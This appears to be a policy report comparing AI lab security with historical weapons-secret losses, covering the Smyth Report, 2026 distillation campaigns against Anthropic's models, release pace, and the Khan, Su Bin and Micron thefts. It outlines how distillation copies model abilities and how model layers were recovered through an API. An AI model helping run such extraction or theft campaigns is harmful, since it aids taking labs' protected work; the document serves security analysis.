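Smyth also said he had withheld the effect of xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons and nearly stopped the Hanford reactors. But the first edition had a sentence that mentioned an unforeseen "poisoning" effect at Hanford, though it did not name xenon. Someone cut that sentence from the edition that Princeton published in September 1945. The Soviet translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition, yet their version included the sentence, so they must have compared the two editions. The cut probably helped them see that the effect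 mattered.

Some outsiders also figured out more than the report revealed. Physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who had not worked on the bomb held seminars on it and submitted a book in 1946. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, security concerns delayed the book until 1948, and officials persuaded the group to drop a discussion of implosion.

People disagree about how much the Smyth Report helped the Soviet Union. Smyth thought that the basic principles and the certainty that a bomb would work had mattered much more than publications or spies. He was defending his own book, but he could point out that the Soviet Union quickly built a hydrogen bomb without any official American account of one. The French nuclear scientist Bertrand Goldschmidt called the report's details invaluable because a new program could learn from them which approaches could succeed. The Soviet government printed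 about 30,000 copies in translation. The report did not replace spying, however, since the design of the plutonium bomb came from Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall.

When an AI lab releases a product, it can reveal that a method works, much as the bombing of Hiroshima revealed that an atomic bomb was possible. The US government made that larger disclosure once, after the weapon had served its purpose, while a lab may make a smaller one several times a year. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that worked through a problem at length before answering. The company hid most of this reasoning from customers, partly so that competitors could not train on it, but anyone could see that longer reasoning gave better answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, along with a paper on how to train one.

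### What a customer gets

When a customer sends a question, the lab's servers run the model and return the answer, while the weights stay on the servers. The lab can therefore watch for misuse, refuse some requests and close the account, none of which it could do to a thief with a copy of the weights. Still, in 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one layer of each of two small, old OpenAI models through the API for less than $20. OpenAI then changed the API to block the method. Nobody has publicly shown a way to recover all the weights of a frontier model by asking it questions.

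A customer can still copy some of a model's ability through distillation. The customer writes many questions on the skill it wants, collects answers from the stronger model (the "teacher"), and discards the bad ones. It then trains its own model (the "student") to make the remaining answers more probable, adjusting the student's weights to reduce the sum of −log *p*(answer | question), where *p* is the probability the student gives to the teacher's answer.

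Distillation has limits. When Google researchers introduced it in 2015, the student could learn from every probability the teacher assigned, for example 90% "dog", 9% "wolf" and 1% "car". Commercial models usually return only the final text, so each answer carries less information. The student also has to be a capable model already, and it learns little about skills that the questions don't cover. Helen Toner, who directs a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that distillation cannot "steal" a model wholesale, but can let a developer shorten or skip some stages of training.

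Even a small number of one model's answers can be useful for training another. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to train a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

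### The distillation dispute of 2026

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic.

| Anthropic's attribution | Period | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Operators linked to Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 on the busiest days |
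| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the first of these counts, and Lawfare reported the spring campaign. The two summer counts come from a September 2026 threat report, as described by ThePrint and in The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. The two Alibaba counts cover some of the same weeks, so they should not be added together. Only Anthropic can see the logs, and part of the apparent growth may come from better detection.

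These numbers are large for customer accounts but small for training data. If each exchange contained 1,000 words, 151 million exchanges would total about 150 billion words. Toner puts the text used to train a frontier model at several trillion words, so distillation could supply a few per cent of that at most. The distilled text would be unusually useful, though, because it would be chosen to teach skills such as programming.

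The main government document is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of what the companies were doing. They described resellers called "transfer stations" that hide where a request comes from, and premium subscriptions shared by whole teams. They advised American labs to look for such patterns, share what they find, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

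The agencies also called distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy, but offered much less support for that claim. Their list of the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and an earlier model, V3, cannot be right as written, because it includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions. The models that Moonshot allegedly distilled include GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a licence that lets anyone train on its outputs. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with the accused companies, pushed for the investigation. None of this casts much doubt on the practice itself, because Chinese researchers describe it in their own papers.

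Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique. When US officials raised it at talks in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official quoted by AsiaOne. The same month, China's commerce ministry said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). The claim may well be true, but it is a weak reply because DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows distillation, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict it.

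How much of China's progress comes from distillation is less clear. The US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know Chinese developers' operations disagreed and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main factor.

Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, made the best argument for Washington's view in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*. Mahmood (2026) cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and argued that copying would produce such a steady gap but independent invention would not. But companies might also stay a steady distance behind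 if they read the same papers, hire from the same pool of researchers and see what each new American product can do. Mahmood conceded that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI. Distillation is probably an important source of particular skills, but there is no good public evidence that it is the main cause of the narrowing gap.

In distillation, a rival puts millions of questions to a lab's model and trains its own model on the answers. The weapons record has no real equivalent, because Soviet physicists could not use an American bomb to improve their own. The beneficiaries include the Chinese military, whose researchers have trained defence systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). A lab can reduce the loss by restricting who may use a model.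 Anthropic said the campaigns it found all targeted its generally available models and not Mythos, which it offers more selectively.

### How often labs release models

The dates below come from the companies' own 2025 announcements and exclude small and specialised models. Which releases count as main ones is partly a matter of judgment.

| Lab | Main releases in 2025 | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
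| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February), Claude 4 (22 May), Opus 4.1 (5 August), Sonnet 4.5 (29 September), Opus 4.5 (24 November) | 68 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 (27 February), o3 (16 April), GPT-5 (7 August), GPT-5.1 (12 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December) | 72 days |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 March), Gemini 3 Pro (18 November) | 238 days |

The pace of releases did not slow in the first half of 2026. By late April, Toner was naming GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.7 as frontier models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 were available by the middle of the year, though the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 on 12 June.

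Los Alamos tested its plutonium bomb in July 1945, and the first thoroughly re-engineered version, the Mark 4, entered the American stockpile in 1949. A lab that released a model every 70 days would release about 19 in that time. This comparison somewhat overstates the labs' pace, because many of their releases are modest updates, and Google's eight-month interval may be a better measure of a new generation. American bomb designers also sped up in the 1950s, but later slowed down a great deal. The W88, the warhead at the centre of the 1999 spying scandal, entered service at the end of the 1980s and is still deployed.

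Frequent releases weaken security in several ways. Each new model needs new code to train and run it, and new code contains undiscovered flaws. If a thorough security review takes four weeks, it takes up 40% of a ten-week release cycle but only 2% of a four-year one, so managers on the shorter cycle have a much stronger reason to cut it short. Labs also take on new partners quickly. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading American labs, and Toner told the Senate that much of it could probably help train advanced models.

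Managers in a hurry also tend to grant access first and review it later. Under the SL5 draft, a lab would rescreen staff in its most sensitive roles every 13 months. In that time, it might release five or six models and reorganise the teams that work on them. Nobody has published data on how much release speed adds to the risk of theft.

Rapid AI progress also shortens the useful life of stolen weights. If Chinese models are about seven months behind, stealing American weights would advance a Chinese lab by roughly seven months, less the time the theft takes. Copying two terabytes through the SL5 draft's one-megabit-per-second limit would use up about six of those months. The Soviet Union, in contrast, got the plutonium bomb design in 1945 and still found it worth copying four years later. Von Hippel says that Soviet designers tested the American design before their own because they feared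 execution if the first test failed.

Algorithmic secrets probably stay valuable longer than weights, because a good training method carries over from one model to the next. They lose their value when competitors discover them independently or someone makes them public. A shorter useful life doesn't necessarily make a secret less worth stealing.

### Publication, departing staff and open weights

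Labs also give away a good deal of knowledge lawfully. Google researchers published both distillation and the transformer, the model structure behind nearly all of today's chatbots. The leading labs now choose to publish much less about how they train their best models. Information about nuclear weapons, by contrast, has been restricted by law since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. *Loose Talk* (Shapin, 2021) explains that the act covered all such information, whoever produced it, and that people later called this knowledge "born secret".

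Even under that law, the government had trouble keeping secret what outsiders worked out for themselves. In 1979 it got a court to stop *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that the author said he had based on public sources. The government dropped the case months later, after a newspaper printed similar material.

Some of what the labs publish does them little harm. Toner argued that test results, risk assessments and the rules a model is supposed to follow overlap very little with trade secrets. Smyth's reviewers had similarly tried to separate what could be published from what had to stay secret, but a training method is often harder to separate from harmless background information.

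Knowledge of training methods also leaves when employees change jobs. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and in 2025 Meta hired a group of OpenAI researchers for its own AI lab. Some researchers join companies abroad. In December 2025 the Chinese internet company Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist. Nothing public suggests that he took any secrets, but he could bring his experience of how a leading lab works without taking any documents. A departing weapons scientist also takes his knowledge with him, but he can go to prison for passing it on, and few foreign employers can openly recruit him.

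A lab can also publish a model's weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-oss in August 2025 and DeepSeek does with its main models. The lab cannot take the weights back, but it can still keep the training data and methods secret. The labs with the most capable American models still sell access to them and keep the weights secret.

### Exported fighter aircraft

Secret weapons and commercial products differ less than the atomic case suggests, because governments also sell advanced weapons. About 20 countries fly or have ordered the American F-35 stealth fighter, and thousands of foreign pilots and mechanics handle it. Buyers own the aircraft outright, whereas AI customers don't own the models they use.

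Weapon makers have lost some secrets through exports. In 1958 Taiwanese pilots fired American-supplied Sidewinder missiles at Chinese fighters. By the usual account, one lodged in a Chinese aircraft without exploding, and Soviet engineers copied it. The United States sold F-14 fighters to Iran in the 1970s and lost control of them in the 1979 revolution.

Even so, a buyer can have a weapon for years without learning how to make it. China bought Su-27 fighters from Russia in the 1990s and later built its own versions, but it kept importing Russian engines for many years because its factories struggled to match them. The United States withholds most of the F-35's source code from the countries that buy it. (Hackers have stolen aircraft designs from manufacturers, but they did not need an export sale to do so.)

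Having customers therefore does not by itself expose a secret. A lab that sells access keeps its weights and training methods to itself, as an aircraft maker does with its source code and factory techniques. The aircraft maker's big advantage is that only approved governments can buy an F-35, and the US government can stop a sale. In 2019, the US removed Turkey from the F-35 program after Turkey bought a Russian air defence system that might have gathered data on the aircraft. An AI lab sells to millions of strangers, and the distillers got access by opening accounts like anyone else.

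Congress went further with the F-22, an earlier stealth fighter, and banned its export. That left the US Air Force as the only buyer, and production ended after fewer than 200 aircraft. A lab could also keep its best model off the market, but someone other than customers would have to pay for it.

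## Private firms that held state secrets

Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-22 and the F-35, is a private company that guards military secrets while competing for contracts. Companies like it resemble OpenAI more than wartime Los Alamos did, so thefts from them may be a better guide to what AI labs face.

Five conditions determine how close a precedent is. The first is a private employer, meaning that a company decides day to day who sees the secret. The others are an international workforce, outside suppliers who hold the secret or can access it, commercial pressure that makes slow, careful work expensive, and a state attacker that directs the theft or knowingly receives the results.

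The table compares three thefts from companies with Los Alamos. A. Q. Khan took uranium enrichment secrets from a Dutch contractor, FDO, in the 1970s. Su Bin helped Chinese hackers steal aircraft data from Boeing and other American contractors between 2008 and 2014. Engineers took manufacturing secrets from the chipmaker Micron around 2015 and 2016. In the scores, "yes" counts as one point and "partly" as half a point.

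| Condition | Khan at FDO | Su Bin and Boeing | Micron | Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private employer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: a university, under the Army |
| International workforce | Yes | No: export law kept most foreign staff away from the data | Yes | Partly: the British mission and émigrés |
| Outside suppliers | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Commercial pressure | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
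| State attacker | Partly: Khan volunteered | Yes | Partly: a state-backed firm stood to benefit | Yes |
| Score out of 5 | 4 | 3½ | 4 | 2½ |

A frontier AI lab would score five. The half points are judgment calls, and the differences among the three companies' scores are too small to mean much, but all three are clearly closer to an AI lab than Los Alamos is.

### A. Q. Khan and the centrifuge designs

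Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up URENCO in the early 1970s to enrich uranium for power stations. It uses gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones. The same technology can enrich uranium for bombs. The Dutch partner, Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), had its plant at Almelo and relied on private contractors, including the Amsterdam engineering firm FDO.

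In May 1972 FDO hired Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had trained in Europe. The Dutch authorities barely checked him. According to Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club*, he wrote on a questionnaire that he planned to become a Dutch citizen soon and listed his South African wife as Dutch.

It is unclear what clearance he received. *Part 1* (2021), a blog summary of a British government file on the affair, says in one place that he was cleared up to "secret" and in another that he was cleared only up to "restricted", a lower grade, but saw more because of a misunderstanding. Either way, the URENCO treaty required all three governments to agree before someone from a fourth country could see the designs. Nobody asked the joint body that had to approve him, and a security officer later had to retire over it.

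A stricter background check in 1972 would probably have found nothing, because the British file contains no sign that Khan arrived intending to spy. In September 1974, four months after India tested a nuclear device, he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his services (Laufer, *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, 2005). Asking the partner governments might have kept him out, but they may not yet have seen Pakistan as a proliferation risk.

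Khan first visited Almelo within a week of joining FDO. He had no clearance for the plant, but his employers let him return many times. In late 1974 UCN gave him the designs of two advanced German centrifuges to translate into Dutch, and he had unsupervised access to them for 16 days. He carried a writing pad around the production area. He also took documents home, where his wife helped him translate them.

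How much Khan took to Pakistan is disputed. A group of Dutch officials, the Bos working group, finished an inquiry in October 1979. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch website on the history of nuclear power, the group said in the version parliament received in 1980 that it could not conclusively prove that Khan had deliberately taken secret data. In the secret version, the group reported that he had been able to copy technology from the 4M, a very advanced centrifuge that the website says was left out of the published version.

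As late as January 2006, the Dutch economics minister told the lower house of parliament that Khan had probably taken no blueprints, only contacts and knowledge of URENCO's suppliers. Laufer writes that Khan took copied blueprints as well as contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. Laufer's account fits better with the fact that Pakistan had working centrifuges based on a URENCO design by 1978. But Khan kept writing to former colleagues for more information, so he probably left with an incomplete set of blueprints.

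The list of URENCO's suppliers was valuable in itself. Pakistan began buying parts from them in August 1975, while Khan still worked at FDO. *The Khan Affair*, a 1980 diplomatic cable from the US Embassy in The Hague, mentions 6,500 special hard tubes exported from the Netherlands.

### How FDO and the Dutch state handled the warnings

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, had gone through a security investigation before he could work with enrichment equipment and was surprised that a foreign colleague could see the same information. The Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), an internal memo on whether the state had mistreated him, reconstructs what happened.

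In mid-1975 Khan asked Veerman to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. That year Veerman twice called FDO's parent company anonymously and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. He saw no sign that anyone acted. In 1976 he raised his suspicion with his supervisor, but only in general terms, because he knew the supervisor got on well with Khan.

The state had meanwhile taken one useful step in October 1975, when Khan was moved off centrifuge work at the urging of a security official in the economics ministry. A limited investigation found no grounds to do more, and he stayed at FDO until he left for Pakistan on 15 December. Laufer adds that American intelligence twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan so that surveillance of him could continue. The Dutch justice minister said he knew of no source for this claim.

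In September 1976 Veerman gave the parent company's directors a detailed account, with a Dutch security service officer present. The following summer he showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan asked him for photographs of secret material. By Veerman's account, a director told him the letter would be dangerous for FDO if the police got it, and it would be better to burn it. In October 1977 FDO applied to dismiss him for lack of work, and he lost his job in July 1978. A Dutch whistleblowers' authority concluded in 2020 that his warnings had probably led to the dismissal.

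Veerman's memories varied over the years, and the ministry could not confirm some of his complaints about the state. A 1976 security service note does support his account of the meeting. A Dutch court sentenced Khan to four years in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because he had never received a proper summons.

In Khan's case, isolation failed at least as badly as vetting, which usually gets the blame. Khan was hired to work on metals, but FDO and UCN gave him the complete designs of other machines, let him read them alone and let him carry papers home. Authority failed afterwards, because managers wanted to protect the company, officials wanted firmer evidence, and neither acted decisively. FDO also had business with Pakistan to protect. The inquiry's attachments include a summary of those deals, according to Stop Wapenhandel's *Documenten verkregen via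 de Wet Openbaarheid Bestuur (WOB)*, and prosecutors later investigated the firm over parts it had sent there at Khan's request.

Government rules applied throughout and would have helped if people had followed them, but the rules also had a gap. Officials assumed that anyone with a clearance could see centrifuge designs, although a clearance check was not meant to judge whether someone might help another country build a bomb. An AI lab could make a similar mistake if it vets an engineer for one project and then treats the result as permission to read everything else.

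### Su Bin and the American aircraft makers

Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman whose company had an office in Canada, helped steal data from companies he had never worked for. The US Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016) describes his two partners as military officers and names a department of Chinese military intelligence among the intended beneficiaries. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the military had never taken part in hacking, according to VOA.

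Su's knowledge of aircraft made the hacking efficient. He e-mailed the hackers advice on which people, companies and technologies to target. One of them broke in and sent back lists of the files he could see, and Su marked the ones worth stealing. In January 2010, Su highlighted 146 files and folders in a 1,467-page list. After the hacker copied the files, Su translated some of them, and the group wrote reports on their value for the intended recipients. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems* sets out this division of labour, which Su admitted in 2016. A judge later sentenced him to 46 months in prison.

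In an e-mail quoted in eWeek's *Chinese National Denied Bail on Charges of Hacking Boeing Network*, the hackers reported that they first got into Boeing's internal network in January 2010, after a few months' work. Nobody discovered the intrusion for about three years, according to a book by the journalist Jim Sciutto that OODA Loop excerpts.

The hackers claimed to have taken 630,000 files on the C-17 military transport aircraft, totaling 65 gigabytes, according to the criminal complaint as reported by The Register (2014). At sentencing, prosecutors cited a claim of 85,000 C-17 files. Both numbers come from the hackers, who may have exaggerated to impress their superiors.

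The evidence about particular documents is firmer. Su translated an F-35 test plan that had taken Lockheed Martin's engineers almost 60,000 hours to write, or about 30 years of work for one person. The hackers also photographed a presentation on the F-22's missile launcher by EDO, the smaller company that made the launcher. Prosecutors estimated that just seven of the stolen C-17 manuals had cost at least $1.5 million to produce. The hackers' budget was a little over $500,000, according to court papers cited in the Washington Free Beacon's *China Hacked F-22, F-35*.

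Better vetting would have made little difference, because the hackers did not need a job at Boeing. Isolation failed because the files were on networks that someone in China could reach. So many outside suppliers shared work on the aircraft that investigators could not always tell whose computers a file had come from. AI labs could have the same trouble tracing stolen files, because they share code and data with cloud providers and data suppliers.

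### The rules for defence contractors

American defence contractors work under two sets of security rules. Classified information comes under the facility clearance system and must stay on separate, government-approved networks. Much of a contractor's technical data is unclassified, however, and weaker rules apply to it.

In 2010 the rules for unclassified data mostly governed who could receive it. Many of the C-17 manuals carried a notice restricting them to the Defense Department and its contractors, and export law made it illegal to send at least one of the manuals abroad without a licence. The companies also limited access to their buildings and computers and made staff sign confidentiality agreements. These restrictions helped prosecutors show that Su had stolen protected information, but they did not require Boeing to build a network that could keep out military hackers.

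The Pentagon has since added technical requirements. From November 2013, new contracts required companies to protect sensitive unclassified data with basic computer security and to report breaches within 72 hours. By the end of 2017, contractors had to meet 110 requirements, including multifactor login and encryption, but they mostly assessed their own compliance. The Washington Post reported that Chinese state hackers took 614 gigabytes of data on submarine warfare from a Navy contractor's unclassified network in early 2018. Since November 2025, the Pentagon has been phasing in a certification scheme that uses outside assessors to check contractors doing more sensitive work.

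The stricter rules for classified data may have worked better. According to Security Affairs, the FBI complaint offered no proof that the stolen Boeing data was classified, and the sentencing papers focus on trade secrets and export-controlled files. But Su boasted that one set of documents carried the highest classification the group had seen in US military material. He may have been exaggerating, or the group may have reached classified data that prosecutors did not want to discuss in public. The case therefore offers only modest support for keeping classified data on separate networks.

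Legally, an AI lab's weights are much closer to the C-17 manuals than to classified files. But the contractor rules apply only to the Pentagon's data. Like a facility clearance, they don't cover what a lab develops for its own products.

### Micron's memory chips

Micron, an American company, makes memory chips for phones, data centres and a great deal of military equipment. The military value of its manufacturing process is indirect, but its business resembles an AI lab's more than Boeing's does. Micron has many customers, its products go out of date quickly, and its competitors hire its engineers.

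In 2015 the head of Micron's subsidiary in Taiwan left for UMC, a Taiwanese competitor, and led negotiations for UMC to develop memory technology for Fujian Jinhua, a new Chinese chipmaker with state backing. He recruited two Micron engineers. American prosecutors said that one of them took more than 900 confidential files and kept some in a personal cloud account, much as Linwei Ding later did with Google's files.

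UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020. It admitted that its IT department had found Micron's material on an employee's computer, and that a manager had then approved laptops outside the company network so staff could keep using the material.

Lyons told the Senate that employees had passed Micron's technology to Jinhua, but in February 2024 a US federal judge acquitted Jinhua because prosecutors had not proved their case. UMC's guilty plea establishes that a theft took place, but it is still unclear how much the Chinese state was involved.

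Micron's main weakness was its lack of authority over its engineers. They had good reason to see the process, and Micron could not stop them from joining a competitor. Isolation also failed, since Micron could have made copying harder. The contractor rules did not apply because the process was commercial. The US government intervened only after the theft, when it cut Jinhua off from American chipmaking equipment in October 2018. That stalled Jinhua's plans and probably did more to limit the damage than UMC's fine.

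A US court later ordered Micron to provide 73 printed pages of secret source code in a patent infringement suit brought by Yangtze Memory, a Chinese state-owned chipmaker. Micron appealed on national security grounds and lost. Lyons told senators that the courts had "enforced the theft", which is too strong, since courts normally restrict who may read such material and what they may do with it. But paper copies are hard to control once they leave the building. Companies generally lack the US government's power to refuse to reveal military secrets in court. OpenAI has already had to let lawyers for the New York Times search its training data, on machines that OpenAI controlled.

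Chip companies have also lost technology to people posing as customers. In 2019 a Los Angeles jury convicted Yi-Chi Shih, an electrical engineer, over a scheme in which an associate posed as a domestic customer of an American chipmaker. This gave Shih access to the company's design and manufacturing services, and he had chips with military uses sent to China. People who open false accounts to distil AI models gain access in the same way, but what they take is the models' answers.

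### Why the cases give no rate of theft

These cases are a poor basis for forecasting how often AI labs will lose their secrets, because they include only thefts that somebody discovered. More than 10,000 American companies hold facility clearances, and the Boeing case does not show how many of the others foreign states tried to steal from, how many attempts failed, or how many succeeded undetected. A researcher who chose only companies with no known thefts could make private firms look very secure.

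The cases show that a private company can lose military secrets even when state security rules apply to it, as happened at FDO and Boeing. They are not enough to determine whether companies protect secrets worse than governments do, because nobody knows how often secrets are stolen from either.

These cases are more useful as evidence of how someone might steal from a lab. The Su Bin case is the best match for the theft of model weights, because the hackers copied large amounts of data over a network. A 2-terabyte file of weights is about 30 times as large as the C-17 data they claimed to have taken, so copying it should be easier to notice. But the hackers needed an aviation expert to choose among thousands of files, while someone stealing weights already knows which file to take. Khan and the Micron engineers are a better match for the theft of algorithmic secrets, because their employers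 had given them access to the designs and they took what they knew to a new employer.

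## The argument that weapons precedents understate AI labs' exposure

People who think AI labs are more exposed than weapons programs usually start from the loss of the atomic bomb design. If the US Army could not keep that design from Soviet spies, a software company with offices in San Francisco seems unlikely to do better. The full argument has five premises:

1. State weapons programs had strong protections.
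2. They lost core secrets anyway.
3. Frontier AI labs have weaker protections.
4. The states that spy on AI labs today are at least as able and motivated as the states that spied on weapons programs.
5. Nothing about AI labs makes up for the difference.

If all five premises are true, a forecast based only on weapons precedents understates the labs' exposure. The last premise is broad enough that one large advantage for the labs, such as better records of who copied what, could make it false. History and recent reporting offer more direct tests of the other four.

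Several writers have defended most of this argument less formally. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that lab security was probably worse than that of "a random defense contractor making bolts". The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, compared the labs to private nuclear facilities and argued that companies cannot defend themselves against a determined state. Harris and Harris (2025) made the strongest claim. They interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project* and concluded that all American frontier labs were "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party had spies or hackers inside them.

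These writers draw on each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Arnold took many of his examples from Harris and Harris. He also repeated a description of the labs as "swiss cheese" that Aschenbrenner had quoted from the investor Marc Andreessen. Andreessen described his belief that China had fully penetrated the labs as an assumption.

### Hurried security and a wartime ally

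The Manhattan Project had strong protections only in some respects. The Army built its security system in a hurry and sacrificed some security for speed. The FBI and Army intelligence shared responsibility for catching spies and did not trust each other. General Leslie Groves also wanted to hide the project's enormous budget from Congress. After the war he testified that the security system had mainly aimed to stop leaks and indiscretions, rather than to find disloyal staff. It prevented leaks fairly well. Most of Congress knew nothing about the project before Hiroshima, and Germany and Japan seem to have learned nothing important about it.

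A critic could therefore object that the Soviet success is poor evidence about strong security, because the Manhattan Project lacked the protections that would have stopped the spies. But institutions that had far more time to build their security have failed too. Robert Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. The Rudman panel found weak controls at the nuclear weapons laboratories more than fifty years after the war. A more modest version of the premise seems right: weapons programs had legal powers and guarded sites that AI labs lack, though they often used them badly.

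The Manhattan Project did lose core secrets of the plutonium bomb despite its security, but the circumstances were unusual. The Soviet Union was an American ally from 1941, and Soviet officials worked openly in the United States to arrange war supplies. Communism also had many sincere supporters in the West. A physicist could pass on secrets and believe he was helping an ally against Hitler. Germany had almost no sympathisers at Los Alamos, where several leading scientists had fled the Nazis. The same fences and censors apparently kept the secrets from Germany, so the loss may have depended more on how many people were willing to spy than on the quality of the security.

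Secrecy also had successes. Aschenbrenner himself describes one from 1940, when Enrico Fermi found that graphite might work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. The physicist Leo Szilard and others persuaded him not to publish. The next year, the German physicist Walther Bothe wrongly measured graphite as unsuitable. With no published result showing his error, the German project relied on scarce heavy water. Some historians think cost also influenced the German choice.

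However, the losses continued after the alliance ended. Klaus Fuchs passed secrets to the Soviet Union until early 1949. Later spies did not need to sympathize with Communism, since Aldrich Ames wanted money and A. Q. Khan wanted a bomb for Pakistan. The precedents support a fairly narrow conclusion, that weapons programs tended to lose some core secrets to a determined rival that could find willing insiders.

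### How descriptions of lab security have aged

Aschenbrenner wrote soon after OpenAI fired him, allegedly for leaking, so he had inside knowledge and a possible grievance. By his account, thousands of people had access to the labs' most important secrets, and the labs did almost no background checks. He thought they could barely stop amateur hackers, and he compared their security to a random start-up's.

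Some of this is now out of date. The security reviews reported in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level at which a lab should be able to stop criminal gangs. *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, compares OpenAI's job advertisements. An early 2024 advertisement for an insider risk investigator asked for at least three years' experience. A 2026 advertisement for a senior investigator asks for eight years and a US security clearance, and offers a base salary of up to $500,000. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

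Other parts of the description still seem accurate. Huxiu reports that one security test reached meeting notes and pay information within 12 hours through a third-party system connected with Anthropic, and that company security teams generally have no veto. According to AsiaOne, the former and current OpenAI staff behind the Reuters report of November 2026 had argued that foreign governments could get sensitive information about the company's technology with relative ease. They were describing several years of complaints, though, and OpenAI has since tightened access.

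Aschenbrenner also predicted that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but there is no good way to check the prediction, because a successful theft might leave no public trace. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they could keep their methods secret. Chinese models have instead trailed by an average of about seven months. That gap is consistent with large leaks, but also with the simpler explanation that he underestimated Chinese researchers.

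Arnold complained in August 2025 that Washington had chosen light oversight and left companies to face foreign intelligence services largely alone. The government has since offered partnerships and threat intelligence, and in June 2026 it briefly controlled access to two Anthropic models. But most of its help is voluntary, so his complaint is only partly out of date. Harris and Harris acknowledged in April 2025 that most labs had improved somewhat over the previous year.

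The premise that AI labs have weaker protections is probably the best supported of the five, at least for protection against a state. Anthropic has put the most capable state attackers outside what its security covers, and nobody disputes that labs lack government clearances and secrecy laws for most of their work. Any precise ranking is open to doubt, because the evidence of weaker protections comes largely from anonymous sources and former employees. Nobody has published a comparable rating of a modern weapons laboratory, so people tend to compare the AI labs' known failings with a secret program's presumed strengths.

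### Money and punishment

Most of the known spies in the Manhattan Project acted from conviction, perhaps partly because few people would risk execution for a few hundred dollars. Money could be a stronger motive in a private company, where a thief faces dismissal, a lawsuit or some years in prison rather than execution, and a foreign competitor can pay far more than a Soviet courier did. Aschenbrenner wrote that a Chinese lab could offer a researcher $100 million at any time. He had also heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had e-mailed almost everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them very senior jobs, which is generally legal.

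High pay makes lab researchers expensive to bribe, but perhaps not too expensive for a state. Suppose a researcher would lose $20 million in salary and shares if caught, and puts the chance of that at 10%. The expected loss is $2 million, so a bribe would have to exceed that by enough to compensate for the risk of prison and for acting against conscience. An intelligence service could afford several times as much. It could also approach people who earn less. Andreessen suggested that cleaners could be bribed to plug USB devices into laptops, and a cloud provider's technicians might be similar targets.

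But the contrast with government is weaker than the atomic cases suggest. Ames and Hanssen both took large sums from Moscow, although American spies can face life in prison or death. Severe penalties do little to deter someone who expects not to be caught. Corporate thieves can also go to prison. Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026) notes that a former Google engineer was sentenced to prison for stealing AI secrets, though it also links to an August Reuters report that part of the conviction was overturned. The engineer appears to be Linwei Ding.

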